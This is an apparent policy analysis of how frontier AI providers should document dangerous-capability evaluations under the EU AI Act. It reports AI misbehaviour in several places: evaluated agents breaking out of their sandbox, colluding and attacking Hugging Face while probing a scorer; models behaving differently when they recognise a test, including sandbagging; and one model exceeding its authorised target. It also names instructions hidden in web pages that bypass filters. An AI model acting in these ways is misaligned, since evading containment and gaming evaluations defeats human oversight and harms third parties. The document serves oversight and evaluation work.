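The Code requires "adequate" access for external evaluators but gives few details. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three aspects, which make convenient headings for the record.

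| Aspect | Range | Invented entry for Model M |
|---|---|---|
| Model access | *Black-box*: queries and outputs. *Grey-box*: also limited internal data, such as the probability of each word, and fine-tuning. *White-box*: full access to the model's internal activity and to training signals | Queries to M-15 and M-16, with filters on and off; the model's written reasoning; no fine-tuning |
| Information | Minimal, substantial or comprehensive, for training data, deployment settings, internal evaluations and safety mitigations | System prompt, list of safeguards and summary of internal tests; nothing on training data |
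| Time | From no access before release to more than 20 business days | 22 business days, of which 8 were on M-16 |

Charnock and colleagues argue that wider access reduces false negatives, where testers miss a dangerous capability that the model has. Testers with black-box access can sample only a tiny part of what users might type, so the result depends heavily on which prompts they try. Fine-tuning can bring out behaviour that ordinary prompts don't, and testers who can see or alter the model's internal activity have more ways to attack it. Knowing what the provider has already tested helps testers look elsewhere. With three weeks or less, they usually lack the time to design new tests or repeat failed ones and will probably find only the obvious weaknesses. In 2025, outside evaluators had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

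The argument is persuasive, but the evidence for white-box testing comes from models with public weights. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no external evaluators who had tried it on a closed model. A white-box attack on a closed model may also exaggerate what ordinary users could do, but is still relevant if someone steals the weights. Reporting the testers' access beside each finding lets readers allow for this. Wider access can also correct false positives, because testers with more time and information can re-run a test that made the model look more dangerous than it is.

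One kind of access can't fully replace another. Some hidden behaviour, such as a response that only a particular trigger sets off, is very hard to find from outside even with the full training data. More time also has a drawback, because the provider may change the model during a long evaluation and release a version the evaluators never saw. The record should therefore identify the model version at the start and end of the test. If the provider can't freeze the model, it should leave a few days for repeating the most important attacks on the final version.

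The taxonomy also has three access levels, which Charnock and colleagues match to standards in the Code:

- AL1, with black-box access and minimal information, corresponds to best practice;
- AL2, with grey-box access and substantial information, corresponds to the state of the art;
- AL3, with white-box access and comprehensive information, goes beyond the state of the art.

They treat AL1 as the minimum that signatories must provide, though they warn that best practice does not always satisfy the Code. AL1 may fall short because Appendix 3 requires external evaluations to use elicitation that is at least state-of-the-art, which a tester who can't fine-tune the model may be unable to achieve. A signatory that offers only AL1 should explain why that was enough for the risk.

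The labels save space but can mislead. AL1 is supposed to come with minimal information, yet the items listed under it include the design of the safety filters and measures of their performance, which the same paper elsewhere classes as substantial information. Christoph (2026), in *The EU’s Real AI Leverage Is Making Compliance the Path of Least Resistance*, wants evaluations specified clearly enough for a regulator in another country to interpret the results. A list of what the testers received would help that regulator more than the label "AL1".

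### Keeping hazardous details out of the wrong hands

Anyone who reads a full record of successful attacks can learn how to repeat them. Charnock and colleagues note that test transcripts may contain hazardous details about particular pathogens or weaknesses in safeguards. Section 2 doesn't require raw outputs, so a provider could argue that it should write down as little as possible to avoid leaks.

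But without transcripts, nobody can check whether the testers graded an answer correctly or whether a fix addressed the right problem. Signatories also need them for the random samples in the Model Report and for any further samples that the AI Office requests. Only a small part of the record is dangerous. An attacker learns almost nothing useful from the number of attempts, version numbers or retest dates, so the danger doesn't justify leaving these out.

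The provider can therefore write the main entry in general terms and hold the sensitive material separately, under the same finding numbers. Charnock and colleagues suggest redaction, non-disclosure agreements, access that expires automatically, and logs of who opened which file. Secure storage can still fail, and the ten-year retention period gives attackers a long time to steal the files. Transcripts showing how to exploit unfixed weaknesses need the tightest control, because anyone who obtained them could use them immediately.

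For M-16, the division might look like this, with every detail invented:

| Part of the record | Main entry | Secure file |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | Five people from an outside firm, two with PhDs in microbiology; 4% of the firm's income comes from the provider | Names and qualifications |
| Attacker | Novices with modest funds and ordinary accounts | Detailed risk scenario |
| Safeguards | Refusal training and both filters active | Filter settings |
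| Attempts | 500 conversations, 20 methods, 8 business days; stopped as planned | Description of each method |
| Success | Accurate advice beyond what a web search gives, as judged by two microbiologists | Marking guide with sample answers |
| Result | No successes; upper bound 0.6% if all attempts are independent, 14% if only the methods are | All transcripts |
| Fix and retest | A-3 fixed by fine-tuning M-15; 25 attempts were too few to confirm the fix, and 150 more will follow | The nine successful conversations with M-15 |

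## How to describe the system architecture

The red team attacked M-16, the released version of the invented Model M, while two filters were active. The filters are separate programs, so even a full description of M-16's neural network would not mention them. They belong under item 3 of Section 2, with the rest of the software around the model.

### Where the model ends and the system begins

"Architecture" has two meanings in Annex XI. In Section 1 it means the design of the network, such as how many layers it has and how they connect, while in item 3 it means the arrangement of programs that turns the network into something people can use. Under Recital 97 of the Act, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. The European Commission's FAQ similarly treats an AI agent as a system in most cases, because it usually has some form of interface.

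The recital doesn't specify how to classify other components. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found that the boundary between "model" and "system" is often ambiguous. They propose practical definitions for today's neural networks. The model is the trained parameters and the architecture needed to run them. The system is one or more models, an interface, and the configuration that connects these to any other components.

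Under this test, the system prompt, the temperature setting and any database that the model searches are outside the model. A LoRA adapter, a small set of trained weights added to an existing model, is part of the model. Filters are harder to place because some are written rules with no trained parameters and others are neural networks. The provider doesn't need to decide whether a filter is part of the model, since an official has to know about it either way.

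The Code (Samwald et al.) counts copies of a model with different tools or safeguards as different versions of that model. Two products can therefore contain identical weights and still be different versions, and a version number that identifies only the weights won't distinguish them.

### A requirement borrowed from high-risk systems

Item 3 closely follows point 2(c) of Annex IV, the list for high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's copy of point 2(c) requires an account of how the system's software components "build on or feed into each other". Prighter's copy of Annex XI has "build or feed into each other", which is hardly grammatical and looks like a copying error. The Annex IV wording supports the reading suggested by the Swedish text, in which components build on one another.

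The requirement suits Annex IV better. The provider of a recruitment tool sells one system with a stated purpose and chose its components. Annex IV also requires a description of the hardware the system runs on, a basic description of the user interface, and an account of how the system interacts with outside software. Section 2 of Annex XI requires none of these. A model provider may have a chat app, an API (an interface that lets other companies' software use the model) and thousands of customers who build their own products, so "the system architecture" doesn't identify any one system.

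A recital of the Code's safety chapter states that risk assessment should include the system architecture, other software and the computing resources available when the model runs, as far as the provider can reasonably foresee them, because these can change how well safeguards work. The recital states this while recognising that the chapter is relevant only to providers of models. For signatories, it therefore largely answers the objection that a duty to describe systems has no place in an annex about models.

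The objection is also weak for other providers. Under Sun and colleagues' definition, the harness in which a provider tests its model is part of an AI system. The provider built or chose that system, so it can describe it.

### One model with two scores

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, shows how much the harness can affect a model's score. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions. The model must work out the rules and goal of each game, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reported two results for Astra on the same day, 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

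The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets the model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and shortens long conversations so that the model can reuse its earlier work.

The two headline scores also differ in reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts. It was "max" for the 62.7% and "high" for the 99.9%. ARC Prize's full results allow a fairer comparison.

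| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At the same effort, changing the harness changes the score by between 36 and 81 points. Changing the effort changes the score by up to 45 points on the Standard harness, but by only about 3 on the other. Someone who tested only with the Standard harness would have concluded that Astra needs a lot of reasoning to do well, which is wrong for the other harness. The better result also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

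Two months earlier, OpenAI had reported a similar effect for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI kept the model's private reasoning and summarised long conversations, as it does in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. The official harness had discarded the reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra are consistent with this finding.

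Both of Astra's scores are correct. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies' models, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with its maker's own tools. Even careful readers can mistakenly compare a score from one with a score from the other. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% on the Provider Adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, both on the Standard harness, which is still a large improvement.

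A company would prefer to advertise the higher of two harness scores and report the lower one in a risk file. If ARC-AGI-3 measured a dangerous capability and the alarm level were 80%, Astra would score below that level at every effort setting on the Standard harness and above it at every setting on the other harness. The games don't measure a systemic risk, and the gap may be a different size on tests that do. But a network intrusion also takes many steps, and a model that keeps losing its earlier work would probably do worse at that too. A signatory's elicitation has to match the expected conditions of use, so the signatory should give more weight to the harness that is closer to its products.

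### Safeguards can be missing from another product

Suppose a filter blocks 95% of dangerous requests and the model refuses 80% of those that get through. If the two work independently, the product answers 1% of dangerous requests (0.05 × 0.2). A second product with the same model and no filter answers 20%. A test of the first product is therefore weak evidence about the second.

Other components can make a model behave worse. Sun and colleagues describe how a Chinese court convicted the developers of the AlienChat app of producing obscene material. The court held them responsible, rather than the underlying model, because it found that components of their system had elicited the behaviour.

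Test reports often leave unclear which safeguards were active. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in one test, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time "without production safeguards", compared with 0% for Astra. The sentence giving these figures does not specify whether Astra had those safeguards. If it did, they could account for part of the improvement.

### Drafting the entry

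The provider should begin with a list of components. *General description of the AI system*, which breaks Annex IV into numbered items, splits the architecture requirement into an illustration of the components and how they relate, and a written description of each one, including how it was developed. The same division works for item 3. Each component needs a version number, and the table lists what else to record.

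| Component | What it does | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Router | Chooses which model answers a request | The models it can choose and the share of requests each receives |
| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions | The text, and whether customers can replace it |
| Tools | Let the model act, for example by running code | What each tool can reach, such as the open internet |
| Memory | Keeps information from earlier conversations | What it stores, for how long, and whether filters check it |
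| Retrieval | Finds documents and adds them to the prompt | The collection, and who can add documents |
| Input and output filters | Block requests or answers | Rules or trained model, how strict the setting is, and who can switch them off |
| Monitoring | Flags conversations for review | How soon someone acts, and what they can do |

Routers are easy to overlook. If Model M solves 60% of a set of tasks and a smaller model solves 20%, a router that sends 30% of the tasks to the smaller model gives a combined score of 48%. A reader who didn't know about the router would underestimate Model M by 12 points. Monitoring, unlike filtering, usually works after the model has answered, so it can stop an attacker's next request but not the first.

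Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, turn Annex IV into a list of checks. Their architecture check requires "complete traceability to risks and requirements". A model provider can borrow this by naming, beside each component, the risk it increases or reduces. The paper classifies this check as a control on documents, not a test, so even a perfect diagram is not evidence that a filter works.

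The next part of the description is a diagram of how data moves between the components. Its main use is to show where data can bypass a safeguard, which a list of components would not reveal. For example, if the model reads web pages after the input filter has checked the user's message, instructions hidden in a page reach the model unchecked.

The provider then records which components were present in each evaluation and each released product. One table should cover both, because a reader comparing two documents will probably miss differences. The table needs separate entries for "off", "none" and "not known", since a blank cell could mean any of them.

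The last part covers systems that other companies build with the model. Annex XII requires the provider to tell these companies how the model can interact with outside software, but it doesn't require them to report what they built. The provider can ask for this information in its contracts, and the Code's recitals mention agreements to share it. A signatory's Model Report must in any case explain its uncertainties and assumptions about how others will integrate the model, and the signatory can reuse that text here. Under Measure 10.1, the signatory has to describe these systems only as far as it knows about them, so it should also state how it tried to find out.

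Outsiders can change a model's results considerably without the provider's help. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, claims in *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the harness and 30.16% without it. The higher score is the vendor's own figure, and a developer can tune a harness to a particular benchmark. Still, a provider should look for such claims about its model and record the ones it finds. A material change in how others integrate the model can also be a reason for signatories to update the Model Report.

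### Model M's entry

Every detail below is invented. The provider of Model M offers M-16 in a chat app and through an API. The diagram shows the chat app.

```
User --> input filter F1 --> M-16 --> output filter F2 --> User
                              ^ |
                              | v
                   web search and memory store

F1 and F2 --> monitoring --> staff review
```

The next table compares the app with the laboratory test and the red-team exercise. Some differences are deliberate. For example, the laboratory test used M-14 without filters to measure what the model could do without safeguards. But every setting in the chat app should appear in at least one of the two tests, and one setting appears in neither.

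| Component | Laboratory test | Red team | Chat app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | M-14 | M-16 | M-16 |
| Router | None | None | None |
| System prompt | Best of six test prompts | P-3 | P-3 |
| Temperature; token limit per answer | 0.7; 50,000 | 0.7; 50,000 | 0.7; 50,000 |
| Web search | On | On | On |
| Memory across conversations | Off | Off | On |
| Input filter F1, checks one conversation at a time | Off | On | On |
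| Output filter F2, checks one conversation at a time | Off | On | On |
| Monitoring | Off | On | On |

For the API, the entry reads: "Both filters and monitoring are on for all 900 customers, who can't switch them off. Customers write their own system prompts. At least 380 supply their own tools, but we don't know what most of these tools do. We asked all customers in August 2026 and 210 replied." The entry is useful because it shows that 690 customers didn't reply. Customers with risky products may be less willing to answer, so the provider shouldn't assume that they resemble the 210 who did.

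Memory is the untested setting in the chat app. The attack in finding A-3 spread a dangerous request over several messages. With memory on, an attacker could spread the request over several conversations, each of which might look harmless to filters that check one conversation at a time. The diagram also shows that stored memories reach M-16 without passing through F1.

The red team's upper bound of 0.6% on M-16's failure rate therefore holds for the chat app only if memory makes no difference, and the provider has no evidence on this. Under the Code's definition, M-16 with memory is arguably a separate version that nobody has tested. The provider should repeat the attacks with memory on, including versions of A-3 that run over several days, and keep memory switched off in the app until it has the results.

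## How much the documentation shows about the quality of an assessment

An official could find the untested memory setting in Model M by comparing two columns of its architecture table, without running the model. Other faults don't show up in the documentation, and good writing can make a poor assessment look sound. Someone judging the documentation needs to know which aspects of quality it shows and which they have to check another way.

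### What a reader can see, and where

The table compares a full Model Report with a Section 2 file written to the narrowest reasonable reading of the annex. The last column lists what a reader could learn only if someone reran the tests.

| Aspect of quality | Minimal Section 2 file | Full Model Report | Only by rerunning tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of risks | Partly. Risk areas with no tests stand out | Mostly. The signatory explains how it identified the risks, and four are compulsory | Nothing about tests that don't exist |
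| Elicitation | No | Partly. It covers methods, access and resources | Whether a better-equipped team gets a higher score |
| Statistical strength | No, if it has only headline scores | Mostly, if it gives the numbers of tasks and runs | Whether the score holds on new tasks |
| Validity | No | Partly. Random samples reveal common faults | Rare faults in the software or scoring |
| Independence | Only whether testers came from inside or outside | Mostly, but not necessarily who paid whom, or how much | Nothing about the original testers |
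| Reproducibility | No | Partly. A reader can tell whether the instructions are complete | Whether others get the same result |
| Link from result to decision | No | Yes. The signatory must justify accepting the risk | Nothing |

Rerunning a test can show that a score was wrong, or that a more skilled team gets a higher one, but it can't show whether the test measures what it is meant to measure. For example, checking whether a written quiz is a good guide to laboratory skill takes a different test, such as a study in which people do the laboratory work.

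The bottom row needs some caution, because the justification in a Model Report may not be the real reason for the release. Comparing dates can help to check this. If a company announced its launch in March and wrote its justification in April, the justification is very unlikely to have guided the decision.

Detailed documentation also lets readers raise questions that scores alone would not prompt. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a review of nine AI companies, lists the settings that Anthropic reported for its cyber tests of Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic ran the tests without the model's extended reasoning and at the default effort, although the model had a separate tool for thinking between steps. Anthropic also disclosed that it had experimented during training with reducing the model's cyber abilities. A reader can therefore ask whether more reasoning would have raised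 the scores, and whether fine-tuning could restore the reduced abilities.

### A verdict on Model M

The file on the invented Model M is good enough to show that its assessment isn't finished.

Its specimen entries cover only dangerous laboratory advice. A real file would also need entries on cyber-attacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. An official who received only the specimen entries would have to treat those other risks as unassessed.

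Elicitation was reasonable but probably did not bring out everything M-14 can do, because the model still refused six questions and nobody fine-tuned it on laboratory tasks. The provider was right to treat its alarm level as reached.

The file reports the statistical uncertainty in its results, with an interval for the laboratory score and two upper bounds for the red team. Its information about the testers' independence is less complete. An official can take into account that the red team's firm gets 4% of its income from the provider, but the laboratory entry doesn't identify who employed the four testers.

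Nobody has repeated the laboratory test. It also used M-14, while customers have M-16. The only evidence connecting the two models is a two-point gain on a general science test, which is weak evidence about laboratory troubleshooting.

The case fails at the step from result to decision. The provider treated the alarm level as reached and released M-16 anyway. This can be defensible if the safeguards hold, but the whole argument then depends on the red-team exercise. The provider had retested its fix for finding A-3 only 25 times and had never tested memory. An official should ask for results on both before accepting the justification.

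A less detailed file on the same model would have looked better, because it would have listed only a score below the alarm level and 500 failed attacks. Readers who compared the two files by their conclusions would therefore prefer the one with worse documentation.

In a real file, these signs would justify further questions:

- a score just below a limit, with no margin of error;
- limits or definitions of success that have no date, or a date after the first results;
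- elicitation methods listed in general, without the tests that used them;
- technical details that come from the report on an earlier model;
- a test that appears in the previous model's file and has gone from this one;
- outside testers with no record of their access, time or payment;
- tests that the best models already pass almost perfectly;
- no failed, abandoned or disputed runs anywhere in the file.

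None of these proves that the testing was poor. A company may, for instance, drop a test because it has a better one. But large test programmes always produce some crashed runs and arguments over grading, so if a file contains none, the company has probably left them out.

### What audits of published reports found

Outsiders can't inspect the unpublished files, so they audit what companies publish. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has done this repeatedly. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that an expert panel assessed eight companies for the institute's winter 2025 index. The panel used indicators that summarised each company's public documents and its answers to a survey. Two of the indicators compared the companies' practices with passages from the Code's Appendix 3.

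The Future of Life Institute found that three of the eight companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) reported their elicitation methods, while the other five (Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud) did not mention any. The three described techniques such as repeated attempts, tools and versions of the model without refusal training. Even the better reports had gaps. For example, OpenAI said in its document on GPT-5 that it had used custom training, prompting and supporting software "where relevant", but did not specify in which evaluations.

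The indicator on external testing, also by the Future of Life Institute, recorded more activity and large differences in what outsiders could do.

| Company and model | Outside testers | Longest continuous access before release | Who controlled publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research | Not given | Evaluators, after company review and possible redaction |
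| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine named groups | Over two weeks, at most three | Evaluators for their own tests of the released model; otherwise subject to company review |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Unnamed | Over three weeks, at most five | Company experts rated the outputs and wrote the reports |
| xAI, Grok-4 | Unnamed | Over five weeks | Evaluators, after company review or possible redaction |
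| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology | Not given | Evaluators, after release |
| Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud | None mentioned | Not given | Not given |

xAI reported giving testers the longest access, as well as a version of the model without refusal training or filters. But these claims come only from its own survey answers, and it didn't name the testers, so outsiders can't ask them whether the claims are accurate. OpenAI's testers had less time, but METR published its full report on GPT-5, which readers can compare with OpenAI's own account. Outsiders therefore have better evidence about OpenAI's testing than about xAI's.

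xAI's answers also show why silence in a public report is hard to interpret. On elicitation the same company had nothing to show. It may have done little, or it may have done a lot and published none of it.

The summer 2026 edition of the index has a similar design and adds Mistral, bringing the total to nine companies. Seven experts graded them on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Five companies answered the survey. The experts could weigh the indicators as they liked, and some indicators measure political positions, such as whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence. The grades are therefore less useful here than the tables behind them. The next table summarizes what the Future of Life Institute found about tests for dangerous capabilities and tendencies.

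| Company and model | Chemical and biological | Cyber | Automating AI research | Scheming or misalignment | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
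| Z.ai, GLM 5 | No details | A score, but not as a risk test | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek V4, Alibaba Qwen 3.5 Max, Mistral Large 3 | No | No | No | No | No |

A "yes" can represent very different amounts of work. xAI's cyber assessment consisted of two benchmarks, while OpenAI's included simulated networks, a search for unknown flaws in widely used software, and tests by three outside organisations. xAI's entries for scheming and manipulation both refer to the same two tests, one of honesty and one of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

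Reporting on elicitation had improved. Five companies now described at least one method, up from three in November. The additions were Meta, which gave a fairly full account, and xAI, which mentioned only that it had tested versions with the safeguards removed. The reviewers still found that almost no company had obtained a genuinely independent review of its evaluations. Only OpenAI disclosed the timing of its external tests relative to internal use. It said the tests finished after a period of broad use inside the company.

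In the risk assessment part of the index, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+, and four companies failed, including Mistral, the only European one. Mistral replied that the index doesn't suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral releases models for download, and outsiders can test these themselves, so its objection to an index of company practices has some merit. The objection is much weaker when applied to Annex XI, because the open-source exception doesn't cover systemic-risk models.

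Reed and colleagues audited three reports from spring 2025 and found that companies described even the same test differently. All three had used a version of SecureBio's virology test. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no human baseline, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave a baseline but no intervals. Each could have filled its gap by following a competitor's example. The findings are more reliable than one reader's judgment because two analysts assessed most of the tests separately, all three authors settled disagreements together, and the companies had a chance to object.

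Reed and colleagues thought that reporting was becoming more detailed, and OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 supports this. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, one troubleshooting test had 52 protocols with three questions each and a baseline from 12 people with PhDs, and an expert at the 80th percentile scored 36.4%.

A report can describe tests in detail without explaining how the results support its conclusion. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that companies usually fail to explain why their results, which often look strong, indicate safety. For example, OpenAI wrote that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. According to AI Lab Watch, OpenAI didn't explain how it reached this view or what result would change it.

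Newer reports are sometimes more open about this weakness but do not fix it. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.7 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. It based this conclusion on a measure of how fast capabilities were growing and on a senior official's judgment, informed by how staff used the model. The report also includes scores on research tasks. Anthropic disclosed that it did not use these scores for the decision, and without that disclosure a reader could wrongly assume that they supported the conclusion. xAI's report on Grok 4.1 gives test results but assigns no risk tier.

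A July 2025 mapping hosted by Oxford compared company practice directly with the third draft of the Code. It is a guide to what companies were already doing, but a poor basis for judging compliance with the final measures.

All of these audits use public reports as a proxy for the unpublished files. A file may be fuller than the public report, because companies remove secrets and hazardous details before publishing. It may also be thinner, if a company writes carefully for journalists and customers but does the minimum for an authority that may never ask to see the file. For example, the Code requires every signatory to assess harmful manipulation, so a Model Report on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 should contain an assessment of that risk even though the public report doesn't mention one. Outsiders can't check whether it does. The Future of Life Institute also acknowledges that it, like any outside assessor,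 cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

### Tests that never ran, and results that went missing

If a provider doesn't run a test that would have produced a worrying result, the documentation will show little sign of the omission. Section 2 requires the provider to describe the evaluations it carried out, but doesn't expressly require it to list those it considered and rejected.

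Human uplift trials, which compare people with and without a model's help, are the clearest example. The Future of Life Institute found none for any of the nine models in its 2026 index. Anthropic had run such trials for Claude Opus 4.6, but not for Opus 4.7. OpenAI had not mentioned a randomised trial since its report on GPT-5. An outside laboratory had run a trial that included an older Google model, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

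A company may have good reasons not to repeat a trial. Trials are slow and expensive, and the company could fairly rely on last year's if the new model is only slightly better. But it should write that argument down, with evidence that the difference is small. Otherwise a reader who sees only the new file won't know that a test was dropped. The simplest remedy is to compare each file with the previous one.

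Selective reporting is harder to spot, because the missing result exists and the provider has chosen to leave it out. This doesn't require dishonesty. A team that gets an odd result may blame the software, fix something and run the test again, and it is more likely to do this when the result is inconvenient. If it investigates alarming scores but accepts reassuring ones, the remaining errors will tend to understate the risk.

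Run numbers are a simple way to check for runs missing from a report. Suppose a provider reports 500 runs of a test and sends five samples, and its software numbers every run in order. If one of the samples is run 1,140, at least 640 runs are missing from the report. They might be harmless trials of the software, but the provider has to explain them. A dishonest provider could renumber its runs, but it would find it harder to also alter the bills for computing time and its cloud supplier's logs.

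### Models that recognise a test

Contrary to the assumption made so far, a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it than it would elsewhere. In September 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental training run.

If a model recognises some tests, the results could understate how often it misbehaves. Suppose it misbehaves in 10% of runs when it doesn't recognise a test, and never when it does. If it recognises 2% of runs as tests, testers will observe misbehaviour in 9.8% of all runs. If it recognises 20.6%, they will observe it in 7.9%. The model would appear to have improved by about a fifth, although its behaviour outside tests was the same. If it recognised 90%, they would observe misbehaviour in 1%.

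A provider can partly correct for this by reporting runs in which the model shows signs of recognising the test separately from the rest. In 1,000 runs of the invented model, 206 might show signs of recognition and no misbehaviour, while the other 794 include 79 cases of misbehaviour. The relevant rate is the 10% among those 794. The correction fails if the model recognises a test without writing anything that reveals it. Runs that arouse suspicion may also differ in other ways, such as having less plausible scenarios. Varying how realistic the test is and checking whether the behaviour changes gives stronger evidence than sorting the runs afterwards.

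By 2026, the leading companies were at least checking whether their models behaved differently when tested. The Future of Life Institute reports that Google tested Gemini 3.1 Pro for situational awareness (how well a model understands its own circumstances). The model did better than its predecessor, though inconsistently. Google also ran automated searches for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) in all risk areas, and in some areas had people read transcripts for signs of evaluation awareness. Meta assessed whether Muse Spark performed selectively on tests of catastrophic risks.

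OpenAI tried to make the test realistic by resampling internal traffic from its coding agents, so that GPT-5.5 faced tasks its staff had actually set. It concluded that the model was slightly more misaligned than earlier ones but found no evidence of high-severity misalignment. Apollo Research tested the same model and found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic harm through scheming than in older models. Because this finding is a comparison, it is less reassuring if the older models were also good at recognising tests.

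Most of these methods depend on reading what the model writes as it reasons. If training rewards or penalises that text, the model may learn to write what its trainers like. In its report on Opus 4.7, Anthropic discloses a training bug that involved supervision of the written reasoning. Few readers would think to ask about such a bug, but it affects how much weight they should give to every transcript in the file. A provider should disclose such bugs beside the misalignment results, and an official should ask about them if the file doesn't cover them.

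### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

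A description of the set-up in the documentation probably would not have disclosed the weak environment beforehand. OpenAI meant the agents to be isolated, so an entry written in good faith would have described them that way. A system diagram would have had the same fault, because it would have left out the connections that the designers overlooked.

The annex's requirement of a method for identifying limitations is the most promising place to show the quality of an assessment. If that method had called for a serious attempt to get out of the environment before the evaluation began, the entry might have included a weakness, or at least a record that nobody had looked. "The agents had no internet access" is only a claim about design, whereas "Two engineers spent three days trying to reach the internet from inside the environment and failed" is evidence, and a reader can judge whether three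 days was enough. The entry should also identify who monitored the agents during the run and how quickly they could stop it.

The Code's random samples would probably have revealed the problem afterwards. If 700 of 1,200 agents joined the attack, a random sample of five agents would have about a 99% chance of including at least one of them. This assumes that the provider samples by agent and that each record includes the agent's messages to the others. The Model Report is due only when the model reaches the market, so the samples could have informed a decision about release but would have come too late to protect Hugging Face.

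Self-reported records can omit an incident because the provider doesn't yet know about its role in it. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. For a week after the attack, even a complete and honest file from OpenAI would have contained nothing about it.

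The incident also casts doubt on the scores from that evaluation. METR concluded that the agents' actions seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the scorer worked, and less at stealing the answers. Whichever the aim, a score from such a run may measure something other than skill at the set tasks. Like other cheating, the incident belongs in the entries on both loss of control and cyber.

### Do detailed records make providers test better?

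A good argument for detailed documentation is that specific false claims are risky to make. "We tested the model thoroughly" commits a company to nothing, but a claim that four named people tested it for 23 days could be disproved by a former employee's account or a log file. Fines have been available since August 2026, so a false entry may also cost the company money. And a provider that has to state its alarm level before the test cannot choose a convenient one later.

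Detail also lets other people correct a report, as Reed and colleagues did with Google's missing baselines and SecureBio did with OpenAI's virology result. Neither correction required confidential material, and an authority with the full file could do more. Elicitation reporting also improved between November 2025 and June 2026, as legal deadlines approached. This is only weak support for this view, because the companies were reporting on different models and may have had other reasons to improve.

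Sceptics answer that writing costs much less than testing. A company under pressure to improve its documentation can hire more writers for less than the cost of a human uplift trial, and without the risk of unfavourable results. *Evaluation Cards*, written by people who build such records, states this worry.

The 2026 proposal would combine scattered evaluation results into standard records with a completeness score. It warns that developers may present a high score as evidence of good testing, although the score measures only how fully they documented the testing.

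Honesty can also expose a provider to criticism. OpenAI disclosed that its external tests of Model M finished after broad internal use, and the index's reviewers criticised it for this, while companies that disclosed nothing avoided that criticism. If officials react similarly, providers will learn to write less, or to write at length about things that don't matter.

Readers may not notice the difference between a well-documented assessment and a good one. Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 people to try their public dashboard of risk scores. Twenty said they understood what a score represented, but only ten said they understood what it did not represent. The participants were a convenience sample, not trained officials, and they rated their own understanding. Still, good documentation could mislead readers who understand a score more easily than its limits.

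Two rankings of the same nine companies give a rough first look at whether companies with better documentation have safer models. The Future of Life Institute's risk assessment grades depend largely on documented testing, while Emmerson and colleagues measure how safely models respond. Anthropic and OpenAI are at the top of both rankings, and DeepSeek and Mistral are at the bottom. The rankings differ more in the middle, where Z.ai is fourth for its models' responses but has an F for risk assessment, while Google is fifth and has a C+. The rank correlation is about 0.65, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. With only nine companies, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about 6% of the time. The order in Emmerson and colleagues' dashboard also changes with its settings, and a model can respond safely even if its maker assessed it badly. The comparison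 is therefore weak evidence for either side.

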